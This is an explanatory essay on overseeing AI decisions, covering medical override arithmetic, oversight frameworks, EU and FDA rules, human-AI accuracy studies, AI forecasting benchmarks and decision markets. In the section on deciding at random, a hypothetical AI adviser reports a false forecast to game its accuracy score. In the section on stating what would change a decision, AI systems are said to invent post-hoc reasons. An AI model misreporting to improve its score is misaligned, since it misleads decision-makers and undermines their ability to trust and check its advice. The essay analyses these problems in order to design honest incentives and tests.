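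Sometimes the reason to override a system is a consequence that the system does not assess. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes a weapon system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of civilians nearby. An officer who knew that a strike would harm civilians could call it off without doubting that the target was an enemy vehicle.

### An overseer who can only say no

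The right response to a flawed AI decision depends on what the overseer can do, so even using a veto well requires knowing what would happen if the decision were blocked. For example, a patient might have a 20% risk of death if untreated. An AI system orders a drug that would lower the risk to 12%, although another drug would lower it to 8%. A doctor who can prescribe either drug should override the order. A pharmacist who can only block it should let it through, because blocking it would leave the patient at 20%.

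The pharmacist needs to know less than the doctor, since the only comparison is between this drug and no drug. But that is still a causal comparison. Now suppose that most of the system's orders lower a patient's risk by 2 percentage points, while a few raise it by 10 because of an interaction with another medicine. Blocking an order is worthwhile if

probability that the order is harmful > 2 / (2 + 10)

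or about 17%. A pharmacist who thinks an order is probably safe should therefore still block it if there is a one-in-five chance that it isn't. The system's error rate might help to estimate the probability, but the 2 and the 10 have to come from evidence about what the drugs do.

A stop button is a veto too. Stopping a factory robot usually leaves everyone safe, but stopping a ventilator doesn't.

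### An overseer who spots a typing error

A nurse notices that somebody entered a patient's weight as 154 kilograms instead of 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, so the software has recommended more than twice the right dose. The nurse corrects the weight, runs the software again and gives the new dose, without knowing how the drug works or estimating the patient's risk of death.

An overseer doesn't always need a causal theory. A nurse can correct a patient's weight in dosing software without one. But the correction helps the patient only because the software's rule gives good doses when the weight is right. The nurse relies on other people who established this by studying what different doses do. The same correction to a mortality model would give a more accurate risk estimate but no guidance on how to lower the risk.

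The nurse also has an easy alternative, which is to run the software again. Without that option, the nurse would have to choose between giving the wrong dose, guessing a better one and waiting for a doctor, and would need some idea of what each would do to the patient.

### Judging overrides from the records

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors make good decisions when they override an AI might compare death rates between patients whose doctors followed the AI and patients whose doctors didn't. If more patients die after an override, the overrides may be harmful, or doctors may mostly override the AI for their sickest patients. The hospital can't separate these explanations using the records alone.

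Schechtman and colleagues prove a similar result for the college advisers at Georgia State. Observational data alone can't establish that an adviser's action is "expertly targeted", which they define by three causal criteria: the action works, its effect varies between students, and the adviser directs it accordingly. To find out whether overrides help, a hospital could randomise which doctors are allowed to make them, at least for decisions where nobody knows whether the doctor or the AI does better.

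### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does a right to object if everybody ignores the objections.
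- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which the overseer has to decide.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars on an uneventful shift may lose it through boredom.
- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject good applicants.

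The second condition, epistemic access, already includes causal knowledge, or interventional understanding. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer needs to understand what the system is doing, how to influence it, "which effects will result from possible interventions", and which of those effects are most desirable. The college official who knew exactly which students would leave had causal power, since the college could pay for tutoring or financial aid, but lacked epistemic access.

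Overseers need to know only enough to achieve their aims, so a doctor who knows from a good trial that a drug works can meet the condition without knowing how it works, as London would want. The condition becomes more demanding as the overseer gains power. A pharmacist with a veto has to compare two courses of action, while a doctor with ten available treatments may have to compare eleven, including no treatment.

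Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, a doctor who is told that a patient has a 40% risk of death, and has no way of knowing what would lower it, isn't responsible for failing to lower it. A hospital that gives doctors such predictions and then blames them for the deaths is asking them to do something they can't. Doctors might still be responsible for their ignorance if they could have looked up the relevant trial.

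Some of the suggested remedies are less convincing. Sterz and colleagues list explanations of outputs and what-if analyses among the design features meant to improve epistemic access. These can help an overseer understand the system. But a what-if tool that changes one of a model's inputs shows only how the model's prediction would change. Changing an input in this way made blood pressure drugs look harmful in New Zealand. An overseer who mistook the change in the prediction for the effect of treatment could be worse off than one without the tool.

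### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by its place in the causal chain. A person is *in the loop* if the process can't produce a decision without them. A person is *on the loop* if the system decides by default but the person can prevent or change the decision. They divide on-the-loop involvement by when the person acts: while the system runs, at intervals afterwards, or in advance by setting limits on what the system may do.

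Their main example is a self-driving car, where one person can have several of these roles. The table extends this example with the comparison each role requires.

| Role | Example | What the person has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The driver must confirm each lane change | This lane change and staying in lane |
| On the loop, as the system runs | The driver can override the car's choice of route | This route and another one |
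| On the loop, afterwards | A manager reviews a week of driving logs | Keeping the settings and changing them |
| On the loop, in advance | Someone sets how readily the emergency brakes engage | One setting and another, over many journeys |

Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so a person can only oversee it in advance, by choosing its settings. That person must know how a setting affects crashes on average, which an experiment can measure, but doesn't need to know whether braking was right on a particular occasion. They can therefore use evidence from trials directly, while a person who decides case by case must also judge whether the average applies to each case.

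The roles also differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the doctor ignores a risk score, no new treatment follows. If the AI orders treatment and the doctor can cancel the order, an inattentive doctor lets every order through, good or bad.

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene to reduce risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is in the loop but doesn't qualify. Doctors are often both in the loop and overseers, because they make the decision and are also supposed to notice when the system is failing. Baum and Laux think this can compromise a doctor's critical distance, so they suggest adding a separate reviewer who looks for patterns across many cases.

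### Stating what would change a decision

An overseer who receives only a recommendation has little to check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. One format for recording a choice this way lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the level of confidence and a *falsifier*, the evidence or change that would lead to a different recommendation.

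Lumbroso cites sentencing in Virginia as a cautionary example. Judges saw a ticked box when the state's risk assessment recommended an alternative to prison for a nonviolent offender. They could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. A later statistical study found that, among defendants with the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave White defendants, but it couldn't recover the grounds for any single sentence. Lumbroso doesn't claim that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, since people can invent reasons afterwards.

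AI systems can invent reasons too, so the proposal includes a test. Someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts whether a specific change to the task would alter the AI's choice. The AI then does both the original task and the changed one from scratch, without seeing the record. If the record implies the choice would change but it stays the same, the stated reason may have had nothing to do with the decision.

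In medicine, a record might show that one antibiotic was recommended because the laboratory found bacteria resistant to another, and that the recommendation would change if a repeat test found no resistance. A doctor could order that test and, as with the nurse and the wrong weight, catch a serious error by checking a fact.

A recommendation can pass Lumbroso's test and still be bad. At the cancer centre that gave radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 60%, a record could correctly state that the software recommended against treatment because the prediction was 50%, and that a prediction of 70% would have reversed the recommendation. The software would pass every time, and patients with fast-growing tumours would still lose a treatment that helped them. Lumbroso acknowledges that passing the test shows that the record predicted the AI's choice, not that its premises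 are true. To protect these patients, the falsifier would have to concern the treatment's effect. For example, it could state that the recommendation is wrong if radiotherapy extends the lives of people with fast-growing tumours.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including this one, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to Leaseurope, a trade association, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

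The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

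All the knowledge on this list is about the AI system. The article gives overseers the power to override but doesn't explicitly require them to know what overriding would do. A doctor who understood a mortality model's error rate, correctly interpreted its prediction of a 40% risk of death and could ignore it at any time would appear to satisfy the list without knowing how to keep the patient alive. The rule that a stop button must halt the system in a "safe state" comes closest to requiring causal knowledge, because somebody has to work out what happens after the system stops.

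A court could still interpret the law as requiring more. The article requires oversight to be *effective* and to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If Sterz and colleagues are right about what makes oversight effective, an overseer who doesn't know the effects of the available interventions isn't effective. But they also complain that the list is vague and uneven, and they expect that courts will have to define effectiveness.

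### What American regulators recommend

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate software that advises clinicians as a medical device if the software meets four criteria. The FDA explains these in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which isn't legally binding and whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. The fourth criterion is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when making decisions about a patient.

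To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the method and data behind it, and the results of studies that validated it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for a program that predicts cardiovascular events such as heart attacks from a few ordinary measurements, unless the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

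How much a clinician learns about cause and effect from such a review depends on the advice. In one FDA example, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The developer gives the clinician the full study reports and a summary of each study's strength, including whether it randomised patients and what it compared the drug with. A clinician who reads these learns something about what the drugs do.

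The same review of a risk prediction can be thorough and still include nothing about the effects of treatment. The FDA's recommendations for this criterion don't ask developers to state which treatments a prediction assumes, so a clinician might not learn whether a predicted risk is the risk with usual care or without treatment. The pneumonia models were dangerous because those two risks differed.

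### Whether people improve on AI advice

Rules like these assume that people can tell good advice from bad. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He concluded that such policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safer.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, partly supports him. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

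*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when an AI disagrees with them. It combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting who would be rearrested. The AI contradicted the person's own judgement in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

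They were therefore right in about 18 of the 34 disagreements. Always following the AI would have made them right in 21, and always ignoring it in 13. So people had some ability to recognise good advice, but they relied on their own judgement so often that their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

This is the opposite of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. The FDA distinguishes two errors that this bias causes: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the system gave no warning. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, since it is rational to turn to other tasks when a machine rarely fails. People in an experiment are there to judge cases, so experiments may underestimate how often a busy doctor accepts advice without thinking.

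Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding whenever they disagree. In calculations that paired recorded judgements, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The method required a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the second person was right in only about 21 of the 34 disagreements, no better than always following the AI. Most of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often, not from catching more of its mistakes.

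Explaining an AI's answers does not reliably help overseers. In the dataset with expert dermatologists, the doctors were no more accurate with explanations of the AI's diagnoses than with the diagnoses alone. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. People did better when they had a source they could check or noticed an inconsistency. Making people decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces excessive reliance, but people like and trust such systems less.

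All of these tasks have a right answer that researchers could look up. An overseer who rejects a treatment recommendation has a harder task, because nobody sees what that treatment would have done for the patient, and some advice has results that nobody can observe. Experiments on skin lesions and fake videos therefore measure how well people judge an AI's claims, but are weaker evidence about how well people choose between actions.

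### When the adviser is more accurate than the overseer

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose a set of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a now long-outdated language model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors, apparently because they didn't make enough use of it.

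The gap has since become much larger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, of an AI system called MAI-DxO that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

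If the AI and the physician made errors independently on the hard cases, the AI alone would be right in 53% and the physician alone in 6%. So when exactly one of them was right, it would be the AI about nine times in ten. For the emergency cases, it would be about eight times in ten. The AI's share would be even higher if the same cases were difficult for both. A physician who overrode the system at every disagreement would therefore make diagnosis much worse.

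Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to override such a system. Physicians need a more specific reason, such as a wrongly entered test result or a symptom that the patient mentioned but nobody recorded. They may also accept the diagnosis but reject the treatment because the patient would rather avoid its side effects or because another illness makes it dangerous. Physicians can act on any of these reasons without being better at diagnosis than the system.

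A diagnosis is also more useful to an overseer than a predicted risk of death, because it identifies a hidden state that determines which action will work, just as a bull's-eye rash identifies Lyme disease. If trials have already shown how to treat the disease, a physician who trusts the diagnosis may have all the causal knowledge needed to decide.

The study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes, such as whether patients would live longer, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. A hospital study was still to come. The comparison also somewhat favors the AI, because hospitals would normally refer cases this difficult to specialists. A simulation doesn't require anyone to notice when a patient looks much sicker than their records indicate.

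A physician who is right less than half as often as the system can't protect patients by rechecking every diagnosis. It seems more promising for the hospital to decide in advance which cases the system may handle and to check afterwards what happens to the patients. Green similarly recommends that government agencies justify their use of an algorithm before adopting it, and produce evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. For a hospital, that would mean testing whether patients do better when physicians can override the system than when they can't.

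## AI forecasts of public events and what decision-makers can do with them

Governments, companies and charities also need forecasts of public events such as elections, wars and recessions. AI systems now make these about as accurately as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, after some philanthropists launched a project to end respiratory infections like the common cold, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one of these systems how likely it was that the US rate of such infections would halve by 2040 (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival system answered 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster answered 5–10%.

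The system listed obstacles, such as the 200 or more viruses that cause colds and the high cost of fitting air-cleaning equipment, but its forecast doesn't show funders whether money for vaccines, nasal sprays or cleaner air would raise the 7% the most. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, sees this gap as the main problem with forecasting as people have practised it. De Neufville writes that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, as well as its probability.

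### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and found that most were hardly better than guesses. He later identified a small group of people who forecast much better, and called them *superforecasters*. AI systems are now usually measured against this group. Researchers compare forecasters with each other because a forecaster's share of correct answers depends on how hard the questions were.

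The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI and human forecasts. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms.

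Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a scale on which a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 50 and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. Harford points out that someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happen and a 31.1% chance to events that never do. A score of 68.9 is far from omniscience, but nobody could score 100 on events that are truly uncertain, and even the best possible forecaster would score only 50 on fair coin tosses.

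The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, adds that many of the questions are unlike those its clients ask. One of the supposedly harder questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

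Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A decision-maker who can already see the price gains nothing from a copy of it. In a test by the *Financial Times*, an AI system matched the market's forecasts of American interest rate decisions but didn't beat them, and its explanations listed market prices as a main source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast went below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a 92% forecast of something that happens has a squared error of only 0.006, so one such decision is weak evidence of better judgement.

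The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same live questions. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

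| Tournament | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer's would appear by chance about 94% of the time, though that doesn't prove they are equal. For the spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have a modest lead. Good Judgment's essay mentions that the professionals had won these tournaments by a large margin, but that stopped being true in 2026. The best individual professionals are still ahead of the bots, since four of the ten ranked above every bot in the summer. The choice of bots also matters a lot, because a team of all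 274 scored −12.08.

These questions resolve within months, so results on them are weaker evidence about forecasts for 2040. AI progress is also an exception. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

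### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

All of these scores are for *plain forecasts*, which give the probability that something will happen. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another is observed to happen, such as the chance of a recession if the challenger wins an election. A *causal forecast* gives the probability of one event if someone intervenes to bring about another, written P(Y | do(X)), such as the chance of a recession if someone put the challenger in office regardless of the vote.

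Conditional and causal forecasts can be very different. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already bad. The challenger wins 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% of the time if it is good. A recession follows in 60% of cases if the economy is bad and 10% if it is good, whoever wins. In 100 such elections, the average results would be:

| | Challenger wins | Recessions after a win | Challenger loses | Recessions after a loss |
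|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad economy | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Good economy | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

The conditional forecasts are therefore 50% if the challenger wins and 20% if the challenger loses. But the causal forecast is 35% either way, because the winner makes no difference. The conditional forecasts differ because the challenger's victory is a sign of a bad economy, not a cause of one.

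An investor who wants to know the risk of a recession after the election result is known should use the conditional forecast, but a voter choosing between candidates should use the causal forecast. Suppose the challenger's policies would reduce the chance of a recession from 60% to 45% in a bad economy and from 10% to 5% in a good one. The causal forecast would be 25% with the challenger and 35% without. But the conditional forecast would be 37% with the challenger and 20% without, so a voter who relied on it would reject the better candidate.

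### Betting on the results of a decision

Before AI forecasters were accurate, the most ambitious plan for getting forecasts to decision-makers was to use prediction markets. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 35 cents suggests a 35% chance. In a *conditional prediction market*, traders get their money back unless some condition is met. A company's board could open one market on its share price if it fires the chief executive and another on its share price if it doesn't, then compare the two forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such *decision markets* to advise on decisions, and later called their use in government *futarchy*.

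In the election example, "recession if the challenger wins" would trade at 50 cents and "recession if the challenger loses" at 20. A trader who understood that the winner has no effect on whether a recession happens could not profit by treating both contracts as worth 35 cents. Selling the first contract at that price would lose an average of 15 cents each time the challenger won. Traders profit from accurate conditional forecasts, so prices reflect those forecasts rather than the winner's effect on the economy.

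Dynomight's 2022 blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a prediction market in which people bet internet points on nuclear war. Prices implied an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Perhaps traders thought that clashes between aircraft would escalate. But they may also have thought that a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks. The prices are compatible with either explanation.

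It helps if the decision comes well before the outcome, as when traders bet on the share price in two years if the chief executive leaves next month. A fall in the price after the firing can't have caused it. But a common cause can still influence both the decision and the outcome. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who buys a company, fires its terrible chief executive out of hatred and then ruins the company out of spite. Traders who suspected this would expect a lower share price after the firing, even though the firing was a good idea.

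### The debate over decision markets

A government could promise to do whatever the market prices favour, so that nothing else influences its decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that this doesn't solve the problem, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. People trade contracts on both coins, and when trading ends the organisers flip the one with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other coin get their money back.

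Coin A is the better choice because it is one percentage point more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect somebody to discover before trading ends whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and traders will get a refund. A coin B contract bought at 90 cents therefore has a 59% chance of gaining 10 cents and almost no risk of a loss. When Bolton Bailey ran this market with real traders, they priced coin B far above coin A.

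In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but says the bias arises when new information appears after traders set the price and before somebody decides. He calls this *decision selection bias* and says he has discussed it since 1999. In Bailey's market, the organisers revealed coin B's nature a day before trading ended, so the final prices were a good guide to which coin to flip, and only the earlier prices would have misled someone who acted on them.

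Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organisers end trading and flip the coin with the higher price, and a 1-in-30 chance that they reveal coin B's nature. If traders buy 200 contracts on coin B before either happens, trading will end first for about 100 of them. The organisers then flip coin B, and 59 of those contracts pay. For the other 100, the revelation comes first, so 59 pay and 41 are refunded. Of the 159 contracts that aren't refunded, 118 pay, so a contract is worth 74 cents. At that price, the organisers will flip coin B if trading ends before the revelation, even though it is the worse coin.

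That mistake makes a difference of only one percentage point, but it could be larger. By the same arithmetic, traders would price coin B above coin A even if coin B had only a 43% chance of being heads.

Hanson agrees that these prices would mislead and proposes ways to avoid the sequence. He says decision-makers should announce when they will decide just before they do so, and should let people with access to their information trade. If the decision-makers don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

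These measures would work in the election example. If traders learned that the economy was bad before they set the final prices, both contracts would trade at 60 cents and the misleading gap would disappear. But this requires traders to know everything relevant that influences the decision. An aggressive leader may not reveal their temperament until they declare a no-fly zone, and a board member with a grudge has a reason to hide it.

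In the comments on Dynomight's essay, Dynomight and Hanson argued about how general the problem is. Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that market prices converge to P(A | do(B)). Hanson answered that they converge to the most profitable estimate, which is also the one to use for decisions. The election example is a counterexample unless Hanson's conditions hold, because the most profitable estimates in that example, 50% and 20%, would mislead a voter.

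Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix a market that cancels bets below a certain price. Suppose two traders agree about everything that would happen if the market went ahead, but disagree about what the action would do in cases where bets are cancelled. Under any payout rule, both expect the same payments and would pay the same price, so their bets can't reveal the disagreement.

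### Deciding at random, and what it costs

An AI adviser rewarded for accuracy raises the same difficulty without a market. Suppose it correctly estimates that closing schools has a 60% chance of ending an outbreak within a month and that handing out masks has a 10% chance. The health minister always chooses the option with the higher forecast and scores only that option's forecast, using squared error. If the adviser reports its true estimates, the minister closes the schools and the adviser's expected error is 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for closing schools and 10% for masks, the minister chooses masks, the expected error falls to 0.09, and nobody discovers that the school forecast was false because the schools stay open.

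*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises two general results about rewarding honest forecasts when a decision-maker uses them to choose an action. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a broad class of scoring rules can't reliably reward honesty if the decision-maker always takes the highest-rated action. Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that every action must have some chance of being chosen if honest forecasts are to earn a strictly higher expected score than dishonest ones. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) applies the same requirement to markets.

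The remedy is therefore to decide at random some of the time. In Dynomight's 2022 version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, including following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides between the two actions. Traders can make money only on a 20, when the economy or a leader's temperament can't have influenced the choice, so their prices predict the result of a small randomised trial. The decision-maker can use those prices the other 95% of the time.

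Randomising means sometimes taking an action that looks worse. If it leads to the worse action in 1 decision out of 40, and that action's success rate is 10 percentage points lower, the average success rate falls by 0.25 points. A company choosing between advertisements can easily tolerate that loss. Randomising is unacceptable for decisions about a no-fly zone, where even one random choice could start a war, and voters would not accept a randomly chosen president.

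Making the random decisions rarer reduces this problem but creates another. If the bets count only once in 1,000 times, they must be 1,000 times larger to be worth the same to traders. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards vary widely and expose the decision-maker to large losses. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a 2025 defence of decision markets, replies that insurers would cover such bets for little more than their average cost. A decision-maker could also run 1,000 markets on different questions and let the bets count in only one, picked at random, though someone must still be willing to make that one decision at random.

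For elections, Hanson has suggested a market whose bets count only if the vote is almost tied, since chance then largely determines the winner. The comparison of Wisconsin pupils just above and below a cut-off relies on the same idea. The market has the same limit as that comparison, because what happens after a near tie may not happen after a clear victory. Dynomight gives the example of a candidate who would start riots after a narrow defeat but not after a heavy one.

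### Asking an AI to separate cause from coincidence

AI forecasts don't depend on bets that pay out, so a decision-maker can ask an AI what would happen if they took a particular action. Several companies already sell these conditional forecasts, but the evidence that AI is good at them is much weaker than for plain forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before his November 2026 essay and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had been improving gradually but were still worse than top superforecasters. None would guess whether they were better than an ordinary smart person. The institute expects better measurements within months.

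The experts also suggested building a causal forecast from conditional ones by adding variables. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a recession if the challenger wins and the economy is already bad, rather than only if the challenger wins, and repeat this for every combination of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable with AI. If the winner still makes a difference when everything else is the same, the difference should be causal. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

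This is standardisation, the method that compares similar patients, applied to an AI's judgements instead of medical records. In the election example, averaging the forecasts for a bad and a good economy gives the correct 35% for both candidates. But this works only if someone has thought to include the economy. Adding a hundred other variables would not change the misleading gap if none of them influenced both the vote and the recession.

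Conditioning a forecast on a consequence of the decision can make it more misleading. Suppose that the challenger would cut public spending 80% of the time and the incumbent 20%, and that a recession follows 50% of the time with cuts and 20% without. Electing the challenger instead of the incumbent therefore raises the chance of a recession from 26% to 44%. But if the forecaster adds a variable for whether the winner cuts spending, the forecasts are 50% with cuts and 20% without for both candidates. The choice of candidate then appears to have no effect on the chance of a recession, because the candidates affect it only through spending cuts.

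Looking only at cases that share a consequence can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose that bad economic news occurs half of the time, regardless of who wins the election, and that a recession follows 60% of the time with bad news and 10% without. Stock markets panic after the election if the challenger wins, if there is bad news, or both. Among cases with a panic, the chance of a recession is 35% if the challenger won, because bad news is still only 50% likely, and 60% if the challenger lost, because there must have been bad news. The challenger's victory therefore seems to prevent recessions, although the election has no effect on them.

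Dynomight advises controlling for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and for nothing that results from the decision. This is hard and sometimes impossible. One of Alexander's suggested variables is whether the country is at war. A war that began before the election might be a common cause, but a war the winner started is a consequence, and controlling for it would hide part of the winner's effect. Decision-makers can avoid controlling for consequences by using only facts settled before the decision, but they have no similar rule for finding missing common causes. Only one of the 1,024 combinations will happen, so the AI's forecasts for the other 1,023 can't be checked against events.

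### Replaying the same game

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use *Freeciv* to measure how plain, conditional and causal forecasting differ. *Freeciv* is a free strategy game, modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations build cities and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, copy it, change one thing and play both copies to the end to see what happens with and without the change. In 2017, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, proposed scoring people's forecasts in a similar way.

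In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an AI system reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts a later turn. For a conditional forecast, researchers count how often two events occur together across many games. For a causal forecast, they edit the saved game and play on from there. In small pilots, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The edit matters because civilisations that become republics on their own must first discover the necessary technology, so they may already be ahead of their rivals.

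A larger study followed in November. For the conditional questions in *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) continued each of eight *Freeciv* games 1,000 times to get the true probability of each event within the game. They asked 24 AI models for a forecast, revealed one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact mattered a lot, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but so often by the wrong amount that the forecasts were no better on average than before.

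After learning the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119. A baseline that ignored the fact and used average rates from other games had an error of 0.064, lower than any model's. Ignoring the fact but using the event's true overall probability would have given an error of 0.015. Most of the models' error therefore came from poor forecasts of the game itself, not from misunderstanding the fact. The models used little or no extra reasoning where researchers could control it, so specialised forecasting systems might do better.

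The causal questions used a simulated epidemic instead. The models read a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people, then forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models beat it by more. But that baseline is easy to beat. When there was no vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat standard epidemic equations based on the same report.

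The epidemic questions also gave the models causal knowledge that real decision-makers lack, namely that the vaccine cuts the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. The models had to work out the consequences of a known effect, which is useful but different from telling an effect apart from a coincidence. The study also can't show whether a model confuses conditional and causal questions, because the conditional ones came from one simulator and the causal ones from another. Testing that would require both kinds of question about the same game, which the institute's plan would provide.

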